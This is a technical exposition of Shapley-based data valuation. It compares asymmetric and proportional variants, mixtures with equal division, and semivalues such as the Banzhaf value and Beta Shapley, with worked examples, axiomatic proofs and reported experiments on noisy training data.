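The weights and classes normally have to come from outside the game. *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) instead weights each player by what that player is worth alone. In Game A the payoffs are then 10.2, 10.2 and 3.6. Interchangeable players get equal weights, so symmetry holds again, and efficiency and the dummy player axiom still hold. But the weights change from game to game, so the rule is no longer linear. It also requires the players' worths alone to be all positive or all negative, so it is undefined for Game B, where all three are 0.

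Fried asks how much of a game someone could reconstruct from its values under every rule in a family. The weighted Shapley values with positive weights, which need not treat players symmetrically, together determine the worths of all 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty coalitions. The semivalues, which are symmetric, together determine only n² − n + 1 independent numbers, or 91 out of 1,023 for ten players.

The gap first appears with four players. Suppose that pairs 12 and 34 have dividends of 1, pairs 13 and 24 have dividends of −1, and all other dividends are 0. Each player belongs to one pair of each kind, so every semivalue gives all four players 0. If player 2 has twice the weight of each other player, player 1's weighted Shapley value is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. However, this example compares whole families of rules. Most people who score data will compute just one weighted Shapley value, which still consists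 of only n numbers.

### Asymmetric Data Shapley

Copying is the main reason for dropping symmetry in data valuation. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) considers a market in which people supply data and a packager processes it and sells a trained model. Suppose the packager only duplicates the whole dataset. If training minimises the average error over the examples, the model does not change. But each copy is interchangeable with its original, so symmetry gives the packager half of the total value.

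The remedy is to place the originals in one class and anything derived from them in a later one. Asymmetric Data Shapley averages only over the arrival orders in which earlier classes come first, with all orders inside a class equally likely. An example's score is its Shapley value in the game whose players are the examples in its class, with all earlier classes already in the training set. The scores in each class sum to the accuracy that class adds to the earlier ones. If one photograph of the dog is a copy of the other, the original scores 12 and the copy 0, instead of 6 each.

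A related idea had already appeared in work on explaining a model's predictions, where the players are the input features. According to *Beyond Shapley* (2026), the Shapley value may fail to distinguish strongly correlated features in this setting. The asymmetric version of the Shapley value allows any probabilities over the arrival orders, so it is a random-order value in Weber's sense.

*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to services such as label checking. Suppose a dataset adds 20 points of accuracy and a label check adds another 4. The Shapley value also requires the worth of the label check without any data, which can't be measured in a real training run. If that worth is set to 0, the data get 22 points and the check gets 2. If the data are instead placed in an earlier class, that worth isn't needed, and the scores are 20 and 4. The paper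 also shows that, once the classes are fixed, efficiency and linearity determine the rule when combined with versions of symmetry and the null player axiom that use only the permitted coalitions.

The 2024 paper tested the scores on census records, handwritten digits and characters from many alphabets. In the census test, the team added 600 synthetic records from the less common income group to 1,000 census records. Adding the synthetic or altered examples to the original data in order of their asymmetric scores improved accuracy more than adding them in order of their Shapley or leave-one-out scores. In a test on hourly traffic records, accuracy peaked after the team added the best tenth of August's records to July's. The setup of these tests favours the asymmetric scores, which measure what a new example adds to the old data. The Shapley value also counts what the example would add without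 the old data, but the old data are always present in these tests.

For payment, the 2025 paper simulated 100 markets, each with three original datasets. Under the Shapley value, the originals' share of the total fell to a half after one round of copying and a third after two, but it did not fall under the asymmetric rule. Both results follow from the definitions, so the simulation adds little to the proof. A second simulation is more informative because it used synthetic data that improved the model by filling out an underrepresented class. Under the Shapley value, these data received almost nothing, and most of the credit for the improvement went to the originals.

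Ordering can also be unfair to those who supply the original data. Suppose a dataset is useless until someone cleans it, and then adds 20 points. The asymmetric rule gives all 20 to the cleaner, because the raw data added nothing when first included. If cleaning without data is worth 0, the Shapley value gives each side 10. Example 1 loses credit in the same way in Game B when example 3 belongs to a later class.

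Much therefore depends on who assigns the classes. Zheng and colleagues put two contributions in different classes only when production records show that one had to precede the other. This restriction is sensible because ordering by upload time alone would penalise whoever uploaded second when two people had independently taken the same photograph.

### Dropping the dummy player axiom: mixtures with equal division

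Equal division is an extreme way of giving up the dummy player axiom. A milder one is to divide a fraction α of v(N) equally and the rest by the Shapley value:

φᵢ(v) = (1 − α) × the Shapley value of i + α × v(N)/n

With α = ½, the scores are 9.5, 9.5 and 5 in Game A and 5, 2 and 5 in Game B. Both parts of the mixture satisfy linearity, symmetry and efficiency, so any mixture of them does too.

Other rules remain besides these mixtures. In the unanimity game of a coalition T, symmetry still requires equal amounts for all members of T and equal amounts for all players outside it, but the outsiders may now get a nonzero amount. Linearity and symmetry make that amount the same for all coalitions of a given size. A rule therefore has one free number for each size from 1 to n − 1, and the mixtures are the case in which an outsider always gets α/n. Another rule gives each player what they are worth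 alone and divides the remainder equally, which yields 10, 10 and 4 in Game A.

A mixture is of little use for choosing data. When α is less than 1, it ranks the examples in the same order as the Shapley value, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number and then adds the same amount to each. It can even be worse than the Shapley value for someone who discards examples with negative scores, because the added amount may raise a harmful example's score above 0.

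A mixture makes more sense for payment, where the equal part is a guaranteed fee for taking part. But with α = 0.1, a supplier who adds 900 blank files to a market of 100 useful ones collects 9 per cent of the total for the blank files. Treating each supplier as a single player, regardless of how many files they upload, would stop this, although a supplier could still register under several names.

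## Semivalues: the values left when efficiency is dropped

Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value satisfy every axiom of the Shapley value except efficiency. Both are semivalues, the rules that satisfy linearity, the dummy player axiom, symmetry and monotonicity. All semivalues average the same marginal contributions and differ only in the weight they give to each coalition size.

### The representation theorem

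Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, proved this in a paper whose journal version appeared in 1981. For a fixed set of n players, a rule φ is a semivalue exactly when it has the form

φᵢ(v) = w₀ × r₀(i) + w₁ × r₁(i) + … + wₙ₋₁ × rₙ₋₁(i)

where no size weight wₖ is negative and the weights sum to 1. As before, rₖ(i) is the mean of what player i adds to the coalitions of size k that lack i. Szczepański (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*, treats wₖ as the probability that i joins a coalition of size k, with all coalitions of that size equally likely.

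It is easy to check that every such average satisfies the four axioms. The converse begins like the uniqueness proof for the Shapley value, with the unanimity games u_T, in which only coalitions containing all of T have any worth. Without efficiency, the other axioms leave n numbers open, one for each size of T: the amount that each member of T gets in u_T. Dubey and colleagues continue from there:

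- The averages r₀ to rₙ₋₁ are n rules of this kind. None is a combination of the others, because rₖ gives everyone 0 in u_T when T has more than k + 1 members. Any rule with n free numbers must therefore be a combination of these averages, with some weights w₀ to wₙ₋₁.
- Consider the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has more than k members and 0 otherwise. Every player adds 1 to coalitions of size k and nothing to any others, so every player's value is wₖ. Nobody lowers a coalition's worth in this game, so monotonicity requires wₖ to be at least 0.
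- A player who adds 1 to every coalition has a value equal to the sum of the weights. The dummy player axiom requires this value to be 1.

Dubey and colleagues assume less than the dummy player axiom. Their projection axiom covers only additive games, in which every player adds a fixed amount to every coalition, and it requires each player to get that amount. On its own, this axiom doesn't guarantee that players outside T get 0 in u_T. For example, suppose a rule gives each player what they are worth alone and divides the remainder equally. It satisfies the projection axiom because an additive game has no remainder, but in Game B it gives 4 points to example 2, a null player.

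Monotonicity, together with linearity and projection, implies that a player outside T gets exactly 0 in u_T. Such a player never lowers a coalition's worth by joining it, so monotonicity requires a value of at least 0. A second game comes from subtracting u_T from the game in which a coalition's worth is the number of members of T it contains. No player lowers a coalition's worth in this game either, so the outsider must again get at least 0. By linearity and projection, the outsider's value in the second game is minus its value in u_T, so its value in u_T must also be at most 0.

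### Which axiom gives which feature

| Axiom | Feature of the formula | A rule without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | The weights are the same in every game | Egalitarian least core |
| Null player axiom | Only marginal contributions count | Equal division |
| Symmetry | Coalitions of the same size have equal weight | Fixed order 1, 2, 3 |
| Monotonicity | No weight is negative | r₀ − r₁ + r₂ |
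| Dummy player axiom with c ≠ 0 | The weights sum to 1 | Twice the Shapley value |

Machine-learning papers often leave out one or both of the last two rows. Wang and Jia, like Kwon and Zou, define semivalues without monotonicity. They attribute this version of the theorem to the 1981 paper, although that paper excludes negative weights.

For three players, the rule r₀ − r₁ + r₂ satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy player axiom, but its negative weight on r₁ can give negative scores to examples that never lower accuracy. Suppose that training on one example alone is useless, training on any two raises accuracy by 12 points, and adding the third changes nothing. Each example then has r₀ = 0, r₁ = 12 and r₂ = 0, so each scores −12. Discarding all examples with negative scores would leave no training data. The two papers recommend only rules with non-negative weights, so the omission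 affects their definition of a semivalue but not their methods.

Monotonicity has two versions. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) applies it only to games in which no player ever lowers a coalition's worth by joining. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, apply it to any player who never does so, even if other players do. Either version is enough to rule out negative weights, because no player lowers a coalition's worth in the game used to exclude them.

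The other common omission comes from the names of the axioms. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) lists three properties of the Banzhaf value: linearity, symmetry and "dummy player". In that paper a dummy player adds nothing to any coalition, so the third property is only the null player axiom. The Banzhaf value has these properties, but so do the rule that gives everyone 0 in every game and the Shapley value multiplied by −1, which ranks the most useful example last. Adding monotonicity excludes the negative multiples and leaves only nonnegative multiples of semivalues. For ranking data, any positive multiple is as good as the semivalue itself.

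Kwon and Zou similarly argue for dropping efficiency by noting that multiplying every Shapley value by a positive constant changes the total but not the ranking. But unless the constant is 1, the rescaled values violate the dummy player axiom, which Kwon and Zou keep under the name "null player".

Other papers avoid these problems. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses a separate name, "marginal contribution value", for rules that satisfy only linearity and the null player axiom. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) starts from Weber's probabilistic values, whose weights are already probabilities, and adds symmetry.

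### One rule for every number of players

The theorem applies to a fixed n, so the weights for 1,000 examples could be unrelated to those for 1,001. Dubey and colleagues also describe the semivalues that work for every number of players at once. They assume an infinite set of possible players, only finitely many of whom affect any one game. Adding a null player to a game must then leave the other players' values unchanged.

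Some rules fail this test, including LOO-First, a score in Kwon and Zou's experiments. LOO-First is r₁, the average of what an example adds to each of the others alone. For a fixed n, it is a semivalue. In Game A, it gives example 1 a score of 15, the average of 18 and 12. If we add a blank file that never affects training, example 1 adds 12 to it, as it does to the empty coalition, so example 1's score falls to (18 + 12 + 12)/3 = 14.

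The test can be written as a condition on the weights. Let qₖ(n) be the weight on joining each single coalition of size k when there are n players. After a null player arrives, every old coalition exists in two versions, with and without the newcomer, and player i adds the same amount to both. The two weights must therefore sum to the old one:

qₖ(n) = qₖ(n + 1) + qₖ₊₁(n + 1)

All the weights now follow from a single sequence. Let aₘ be the weight on joining all m other players in a game with m + 1 players, so a₀ = 1. With three players, the weight on joining both others is a₂, the weight on joining each single player is a₁ − a₂, and the weight on joining nobody is 1 − 2a₁ + a₂. With more players, the weights are longer differences of the same kind, and none may be negative.

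A classical theorem states which sequences meet this condition. They are the sequences of moments, in which aₘ is the average value of tᵐ for a number t drawn at random between 0 and 1. The distribution of t is a probability measure on [0, 1], which may be spread out or concentrated on single points. Each semivalue corresponds to exactly one such measure, and its size weights are

wₖ = C(n − 1, k) × the average of tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ

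where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the other n − 1 players. This is the probability that exactly k of the others are present if each is present independently with chance t. A semivalue can therefore be computed in three steps: draw t, include each other player with probability t, and measure what player i adds. The average over many repetitions is i's value.

Dubey and colleagues' second proof shows where the chance t comes from. They treat player i's weights as the probabilities that particular sets of other players are present. By symmetry, each set's probability depends only on its size. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events with this property behaves like repeated tosses of one coin with a randomly chosen bias. Here, each toss decides whether one of the other players is present, and the bias is t.

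Weber's *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (1979) instead treats t as player i's position in an order of arrival. The other players' positions are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, and player i joins everyone whose position comes before t. If t is also uniform, the result is the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value results when each player believes their own position is exactly 1/2.

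Li and colleagues combine the requirement about null players with the dummy player axiom into one axiom they call consistency. Under this axiom, a newcomer who adds c to every coalition must get c, and everyone else's value must stay the same.

### The Banzhaf and Beta weights

| Semivalue | Distribution of t | Size weight wₖ | Weights for three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | uniform | 1/n | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
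| Banzhaf value | always 1/2 | C(n − 1, k)/2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Beta(2,1) | density 2(1 − t) | 2(n − k)/(n(n + 1)) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
| Leave-one-out | always 1 | 1 for k = n − 1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The Banzhaf value began as a measure of voting power. Haimanko (2017), in *The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games*, describes it as a player's expected contribution to a coalition that each other player joins with probability 1/2. In a yes-or-no vote, this is a voter's chance of deciding the result when all the others vote at random.

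The Banzhaf value gives every coalition equal weight, so sizes near half of the players get the most weight, because more coalitions have those sizes. With 1,000 training examples, about 95 per cent of the weight falls on coalitions of 469 to 530 examples. A weighted Banzhaf value shifts the weight toward smaller or larger coalitions by fixing t at a number between 0 and 1 other than 1/2.

Beta Shapley is Kwon and Zou's name for the semivalues in which t has a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on [0, 1]. It has two positive parameters, α and β, and the density of t is proportional to

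tᵝ⁻¹ × (1 − t)ᵅ⁻¹

The first parameter, α, is attached to 1 − t here, whereas statisticians usually attach it to t. A large α therefore favours small coalitions, and a large β favours large ones. Li and colleagues print the exponents as 1 − β and 1 − α, which must be a mistake, because the area under that curve is infinite when α = 2.

Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, and Beta(1,β) approaches leave-one-out as β grows. On average, a fraction β/(α + β) of the other players is present. With 200 examples, the number in Kwon and Zou's main experiments, the average coalition has 99.5 members under the Shapley value, about 12 under Beta(16,1) and about 187 under Beta(1,16). The size weights also have a closed form, so nobody needs to evaluate an integral:

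wₖ = C(n − 1, k) × [β(β + 1)…(β + k − 1)] × [α(α + 1)…(α + n − k − 2)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + n − 2)]

A bracketed product with no factors equals 1. For Beta(2,1) and three players, the formula gives (2 × 3)/(3 × 4) = 1/2 for the empty coalition, 1/3 for size one and 1/6 for size two. The best of these semivalues for training data depends on the task and on how noisy the measured accuracies are.

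### Game A under four semivalues

In Game A, example 1 has average marginal contributions of 12, 15 and 6, and example 3 has 6, 6 and −6. Under Beta(2,1), example 1 scores 12/2 + 15/3 + 6/6 = 12 and example 3 scores 6/2 + 6/3 − 6/6 = 4.

| Semivalue | Game A | Total | Game B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 11, 11, 2 | 24 | 6, 0, 6 | 12 |
| Banzhaf value | 12, 12, 3 | 27 | 6, 0, 6 | 12 |
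| Beta(2,1) | 12, 12, 4 | 28 | 4, 0, 4 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 6, 6, −6 | 6 | 12, 0, 12 | 24 |

The chance t makes it possible to compare all semivalues at once. If each other example is present with chance t, the expected contributions in Game A are

- examples 1 and 2: 12 + 6t − 12t²
- example 3: 6 − 12t²

The coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends from earlier. Example 1 always adds its own dividend of 12. It adds the dividend of 6 it shares with example 2 only if example 2 is present, which has probability t, and the dividend of −12 only if both other examples are present, which has probability t². Each semivalue averages these two curves over its own distribution of t.

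Example 3's curve starts at 6, reaches zero when t is about 0.71, and ends at −6, so a semivalue that puts enough weight on nearly complete training sets gives it a negative score. Example 1's curve is higher by 6 + 6t, which is positive for every t. Example 3 ranks last in Game A under every semivalue, even those that give it a positive score.

### From efficiency to equal weights

Efficiency leaves only the Shapley value because, as Weber's scheme showed, the total weight on completing a coalition T must equal the total weight on extending it. The difference between these two totals is the coefficient of v(T) in the sum of all the players' values. In terms of the size weights, if T has t members (t is now a number of players), the coefficient is

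n × (wₜ₋₁ − wₜ)/C(n, t)

and the coefficient of v(N) is n × wₙ₋₁. Efficiency requires the first to be 0 for each t from 1 to n − 1 and the second to be 1, so every size weight is 1/n.

Weber shows that a narrower condition, on simple games alone, is enough. In these games, every coalition either wins, with a worth of 1, or loses, with a worth of 0, and gaining members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. The Shapley value is the only semivalue whose values sum to 1 in every simple game that some coalition can win. The proof for a fixed n uses the games in which a coalition wins when it has more than k members. Each player's value is then wₖ, so the total is n × wₖ, which equals 1 only if wₖ = 1/n.

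The coefficients also explain the totals in the table. Let Aₜ be the average worth of the coalitions with t members. Then the total is

n × [(w₀ − w₁) × A₁ + (w₁ − w₂) × A₂ + … + (wₙ₋₂ − wₙ₋₁) × Aₙ₋₁ + wₙ₋₁ × v(N)]

In Game A, v averages 10 over single examples and 22 over pairs, and v(N) is 24. The Banzhaf values therefore sum to 3 × (−10/4 + 22/4 + 24/4) = 27, and the leave-one-out values sum to 3 × (24 − 22) = 6.

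Kwon and Zou state that two semivalues with equal totals in every game are identical, and they cite a survey by Monderer and Samet (2002), *Variations on the Shapley value*, for the proof. The result also follows directly from the formula. If the totals agree in every game, the coefficients must agree, so both semivalues have the same wₙ₋₁ and the same differences between neighbouring weights, and therefore the same weights.

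Kwon and Zou suggest that this could help a practitioner who already knows what the total should be. But knowing the total for one training set is not enough to identify a single semivalue. The Shapley and Banzhaf values have the same total in Game B. In Game A, a semivalue with weights 7/8, 0 and 1/8 has the same total as the Banzhaf value, 27, but its scores are 11.25, 11.25 and 4.5 instead of 12, 12 and 3.

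### Restoring efficiency by rescaling

A natural way to restore efficiency is to multiply all the scores in a game by the number that makes them sum to v(N). According to Weber, most applications of the Banzhaf value had used a rescaled version. In Game A the multiplier is 24/27, and the scores become 10.67, 10.67 and 2.67. In Game B the multiplier is 1, so the scores stay the same.

The rescaled rule is no longer linear because the multiplier changes from game to game. Its scores on the two halves of the test set average 8.33, 5.33 and 4.33, but its scores on the whole set are 8.31, 5.54 and 4.15. It also violates the dummy player axiom, since a photograph that always adds 2 points will score more or less than 2 whenever the multiplier isn't 1.

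Weber objects that the sum used for rescaling combines different players' subjective probabilities, which he compares to adding apples and oranges. He illustrates the consequences with a vote in which a motion needs 55 votes out of 100. Three large voters have 40, 30 and 20 votes, and a great many small voters share the other 10. If the small voters vote at random, about 5 of their votes will be in favour. If the large voters with 30 and 20 votes are also in favour, the total is almost exactly 55, so a single small voter may decide the result.

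With m small voters, each one's chance of being decisive shrinks only like 1/√m, so the sum of their Banzhaf values grows without limit. After rescaling, the shares of all three large voters fall towards 0. If the largest voter gives a tiny part of its 40 votes to the small voters, the near-tie disappears and the three large voters get about a third each, so the largest voter gains power by giving away votes.

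Totals can also far exceed v(N) when the players are training examples. Suppose a model needs at least 51 of 101 examples to learn a task, and any further examples make no difference. Adding an example changes the result only when exactly 50 of the other 100 are present. Under the Banzhaf value, this has a probability of about 0.08, so the 101 scores sum to about 8 times v(N). Leave-one-out scores are all 0 in this game, but they would sum to 101 times v(N) if the task required all 101 examples.

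Dubey and colleagues prove that when t has a density and no player ever lowers a coalition's worth by joining it, the players' values total at most v(N) times the maximum density of t. That maximum is 1 for the Shapley value, 2 for Beta(2,1) and 16 for Beta(16,1). The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out concentrate t on a single point, so t has no density, and no fixed multiple of v(N) limits the total for every number of players.

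## Choosing a semivalue for training data

Without efficiency, the axioms don't determine how to weight subsets of different sizes, so anyone scoring training data has to choose the weights on other grounds. Researchers have mostly looked for weights that give useful rankings even when the measured accuracies are noisy.

### Whether scores for data should add up

Kwon and Zou consider efficiency inessential in machine learning, and Wang and Jia summarise two reasons for this view. First, the utility function often has no direct connection to money, so the scores need not sum to the total utility. Second, many applications, such as finding mislabelled examples, use only the ranking. Li and colleagues likewise describe efficiency as a normalisation step that is redundant when only the ranking matters.

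However, efficiency fixes the size weights as well as the scale, and other weights can rank the examples differently. For example, the two near-identical photographs of a dog are worth 12 points separately or together. If a third photograph always contributes 5 points, the Shapley value gives each dog photograph 6 points and ranks both above the third, while leave-one-out gives each 0 and ranks both below it.

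The main argument for keeping efficiency is that a buyer with a fixed budget, as in the market for patient records that Jia and colleagues were building, cannot pay out more than that budget. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley value, which is efficient, to study what a fair price would be for a dataset of human preferences used to train a language model.

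Suppose a buyer pays $100 for every percentage point in Game A, or $2,400 in all. Under the Shapley value, the suppliers of the three examples get $1,100, $1,100 and $200. The Banzhaf values sum to 27 points, so a buyer who used them would overpay by $300. Rescaling them corrects the total, but the rescaled rule isn't linear, so the payments depend on how the buyer divides the test. On the whole test set, the buyer owes $1,800 for 18 points. The Shapley value gives the third supplier $400 of this however the test is divided. The rescaled Banzhaf value gives $415 if the buyer rescales once for the whole test, but $433 if the buyer settles the two halves separately at $50 a point.

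Rescaling can also fail. In Game A the leave-one-out scores sum to 6, so the buyer would have to multiply them by 4, and the third supplier would owe $2,400. For the two dog photographs alone, the scores sum to 0, so no multiplier works.

But efficiency determines the payments only when the budget is proportional to the accuracy gained. If the buyer instead offers $1,200 for each half of the test, whatever the accuracy, even Shapley values need rescaling, to $50 a point in Game A and $100 a point in Game B, and the third supplier gets $700. If the buyer offers a single prize of $2,400 for the whole test, the same supplier gets $533. A contract that pays per point is therefore a good reason to keep efficiency, while a fixed prize is a weaker one because every rule then has to convert scores into shares.

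### Beta Shapley: less weight on large training sets

Kwon and Zou argue for unequal weights because an example's effect shrinks and becomes harder to detect as the rest of the training set grows. When the performance measure is the log-likelihood, for instance, the example's marginal contribution to a coalition of size k falls at least as fast as 1/k² under mild conditions.

Averaging also removes less of the noise at large sizes. Small coalitions drawn from the same data have few members in common, so their peculiarities tend to cancel out. Large coalitions overlap heavily, and an average over them still depends on which examples someone happened to collect. Kwon and Zou prove that, over random draws of the other examples, the variance of the average marginal contribution rₖ(i) is close to

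(k + 1)² × ζ/n

where ζ is the variance in i's contribution that comes from a single other example.

This formula alone doesn't prove that large coalitions are less informative, because ζ also depends on k and may shrink as k grows. The theorem also assumes that k grows more slowly than √n, which is only about 14 for 200 examples. The evidence against giving weight to coalitions of 150 examples therefore comes from experiments.

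Kwon and Zou simulated datasets of 500 examples and estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of rₖ(i), the absolute value of its mean divided by its standard deviation. The ratio generally fell as coalitions grew, for both regression and classification. In a second experiment, they flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of 200 examples and compared the average marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled examples. Clean examples contributed clearly more to small coalitions, but for coalitions of 150 or more, the 95 per cent confidence bands of the two groups overlapped in all four datasets shown. The validation set had only 200 examples, so accuracy moved in steps of half a percentage point, which probably hid many small effects.

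The Shapley value puts a quarter of its weight on these uninformative sizes. Beta Shapley can avoid them. The closed form given earlier supplies w₀, and the other weights are easy to compute one after another. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gives a recursion for the weight on each single coalition. Multiplying by the number of coalitions of each size turns it into

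wₖ = wₖ₋₁ × (n − k)/k × (β + k − 1)/(α + n − 1 − k)

In this form, the calculation needs no huge binomial coefficients. Wang and Jia had left Beta Shapley out of their tests on datasets of 1,000 or more examples because of numerical instability.

Kwon and Zou compared the scores on 15 datasets, training logistic regression models on 200 examples from each. To find flipped labels, they divided the scores into two clusters and flagged every example at or below the mean of the lower cluster. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that were mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples they flagged. They also trained models on 50 of the 200 examples, sampling high-scoring examples more often and excluding those with negative scores.

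| Score | Weight on coalitions of 150 or more | F1 for flipped labels | Accuracy with 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO-First (r₁) | 0% | 0.442 | 75.0% |
| Beta(16,1) | under 0.1% | 0.458 | 75.7% |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.4% | 0.451 | 75.7% |
| Shapley value | 25% | 0.411 | 74.9% |
| Beta(1,4) | 68% | 0.259 | 61.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 0.178 | 56.4% |

Flagging half of the examples at random would give an F1 of about 0.17, so leave-one-out found almost nothing. Its accuracy with 50 examples was also far below random selection's 72.2 per cent. Beta(16,1) found flipped labels better than a method designed for that purpose, which scored 0.42. LOO-First did slightly worse than Beta(16,1), which Kwon and Zou attribute to training often failing with so few examples.

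The Shapley value had a slight advantage in one task, removing the lowest-scoring examples from the full dataset. Kwon and Zou attribute this to its weight on large coalitions, since the full dataset is the largest coalition. The best weights therefore depend partly on the size of the training sets for which the scores will be used.

Kwon and Zou also prove that, for a broad class of statistical estimators, sampling examples in proportion to the size of their Beta Shapley values gives the smallest possible variance as the dataset grows. The result also holds for the Shapley value, so it does not support favouring small coalitions.

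### Training noise and the Banzhaf value

Kwon and Zou's logistic regression models have practically no training noise, but neural networks do. In Wang and Jia's five CIFAR-10 runs, the Shapley value's rankings were little more consistent than those from leave-one-out. For 20 images, five of them mislabelled, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, about 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. In a wider comparison of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than 10 per cent of the images that leave-one-out placed in a top or bottom group stayed there in all five runs, and the same was true of the Shapley value.

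Training several models on each coalition and averaging their accuracies would reduce the noise, but it multiplies the computation. Wang and Jia instead looked for the semivalue whose rankings are most robust to noise. They considered pairs of examples i and j for which adding i rather than j gives, on average, at least τ more accuracy at every coalition size. Without noise, every semivalue ranks i above j. The total error due to noise is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the measured worths of all coalitions. A semivalue's safety margin is the smallest total error that can produce a tie or reverse the ranking for at least one such pair.

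Examples 1 and 3 in Game A are such a pair. Example 1 leads by v(1) − v(3) = 6 when added to the empty set and by v(12) − v(23) = 12 when added to example 2. Leave-one-out uses only the lead of 12. If one training run puts v(12) 6 points too low and another puts v(23) 6 points too high, both come out as 24 and the examples tie under leave-one-out. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average the two leads, so the same errors reduce example 1's lead from 9 points to 3.

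Errors do the most damage where a semivalue puts the most weight. Unequal weights therefore leave some coalitions where a small error matters a great deal, while equal weights on all coalitions leave no such weak spot. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. They give these margins:

- Leave-one-out: τ
- Shapley value: τ × (n − 1)/√(the sum of 1/C(n − 2, k) for k from 0 to n − 2)
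- Banzhaf value: τ × 2^(n/2 − 1)

For 20 examples, these margins are τ, about 13τ and 512τ. By the definition above, all three should be smaller by a factor of √2, because the error can be split between two worths, as in Game A, but this doesn't affect the comparison. With three examples, the Shapley and Banzhaf values have the same margin.

The safety margin is a worst-case measure that allows for errors an adversary might choose, whereas training noise is not chosen to reverse rankings. Wang and Jia defend the worst-case assumption by arguing that the distribution of training noise is hard to analyse even for one-dimensional linear regression, and that errors can also come from software bugs or attacks. They acknowledge that it may be too strong when the source of the noise is known.

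The exponential advantage is also smaller in practice than in the formula. It applies to exact Banzhaf values, which average the errors of all 2ⁿ models. An estimate based on a few thousand models can average only a few thousand errors. The guarantee also covers only pairs in which the same example is better at every size. Covert and colleagues found that the most useful example at one size is often not the most useful at another. When the better example in a pair changes with size, the size weights determine which ranks higher even without noise, and the safety margin gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

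Wang and Jia also tested the scores on 13 datasets with neural networks. When they used the scores to decide how often to train on each example, the Banzhaf value gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 datasets. Although its ranking was much more stable, the margins were mostly small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.2 per cent with Banzhaf weights, 63.5 with Shapley weights and 60.9 with no weighting. The Banzhaf value was best at finding flipped labels on only six datasets, while the Shapley value and Beta(4,1) were each best on three.

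### Reusing every trained model

The obvious way to estimate a semivalue is to draw a coalition without player i, train one model with i and one without, and record the difference. These two models provide information only about i, so the procedure has to be repeated for every other player.

Wang and Jia's maximum sample reuse estimator for the Banzhaf value uses each trained model to help score every example. It forms a coalition by including each example independently with probability 1/2, trains a model on that coalition, and repeats this many times. The score of example i is the average accuracy of the models trained with i minus the average accuracy of those trained without it. In Game A, the four coalitions with example 1 have an average worth of 21 and the four without it average 9, so its score is 12. For example 3, the averages are 16.5 and 13.5, so its score is 3.

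To get all n scores within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of models this method needs grows in proportion to

(1/ε²) × log(n/δ)

The simple method requires n times as many models. Wang and Jia also prove that any method requires a number of models at least proportional to 1/ε, so a method that uses fewer models may still be possible. For 1,000 examples, an error of one percentage point and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 100,000 models even with reuse, before any constant factor, and many examples change accuracy by less than that error.

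This subtraction doesn't work for the Shapley value, which corresponds to a coin whose bias t varies from one coalition to the next. Coalitions that contain i then tend to have a higher t, so they contain more of the other examples. The difference between the averages would give i credit for the extra data. The subtraction works for any coin whose bias stays fixed, although Wang and Jia write that only the Banzhaf value has an estimator of this kind. Li and Yu use fixed-bias coins to estimate the weighted Banzhaf values in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023).

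For other semivalues, one can sample each coalition size separately. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) derives the variance of the resulting estimate. With B draws at each size, it is

the sum over k of wₖ² × σₖ²/B

where σₖ² is the variance of i's marginal contributions to coalitions of size k. Sizes with little weight hardly affect the error. Beta(16,1) therefore needs almost no models trained on more than half of a 200-example dataset, and the small models it does need are cheaper to train. Kwon and Zou's algorithm doesn't take advantage of this, because it draws all sizes equally often and applies the weights afterwards.

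### Noise with a known structure

Li and Yu asked which semivalue is most robust when something is known about the noise. In their model, each example supplies one random factor if it is in the training set and another if it is absent, and the error in v(S) is the product of all n factors. They call this Kronecker noise, after the matrix product that gives the covariances of the errors. The factor for an absent example has variance a, the factor for a present one has variance b, and the covariance between the two is c. These values are the same for every example.

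Li and Yu measure the uncertainty in the whole set of scores by its entropy, and look for the semivalue with the smallest entropy in the worst case. If c is less than both a and b, it is always a weighted Banzhaf value, with

t = (a − c)/(a + b − 2c)

When a = b, the formula gives t = 1/2, which is the Banzhaf value. When a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0, accuracy becomes less noisy as the training set grows, and t = 0.75. The formula gives more weight to the training set sizes at which accuracy can be measured more reliably.

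The model makes the strong assumption that each additional example multiplies the variance of the error by the same factor, b/a. Li and Yu call it idealised and could check the formula on real training noise only in small cases. Using ten training examples from each of two datasets, they estimated the best t as 0.5255 and 0.5341. Both are close to 0.5, which gives the Banzhaf value, and produced the most consistent rankings in those tests.

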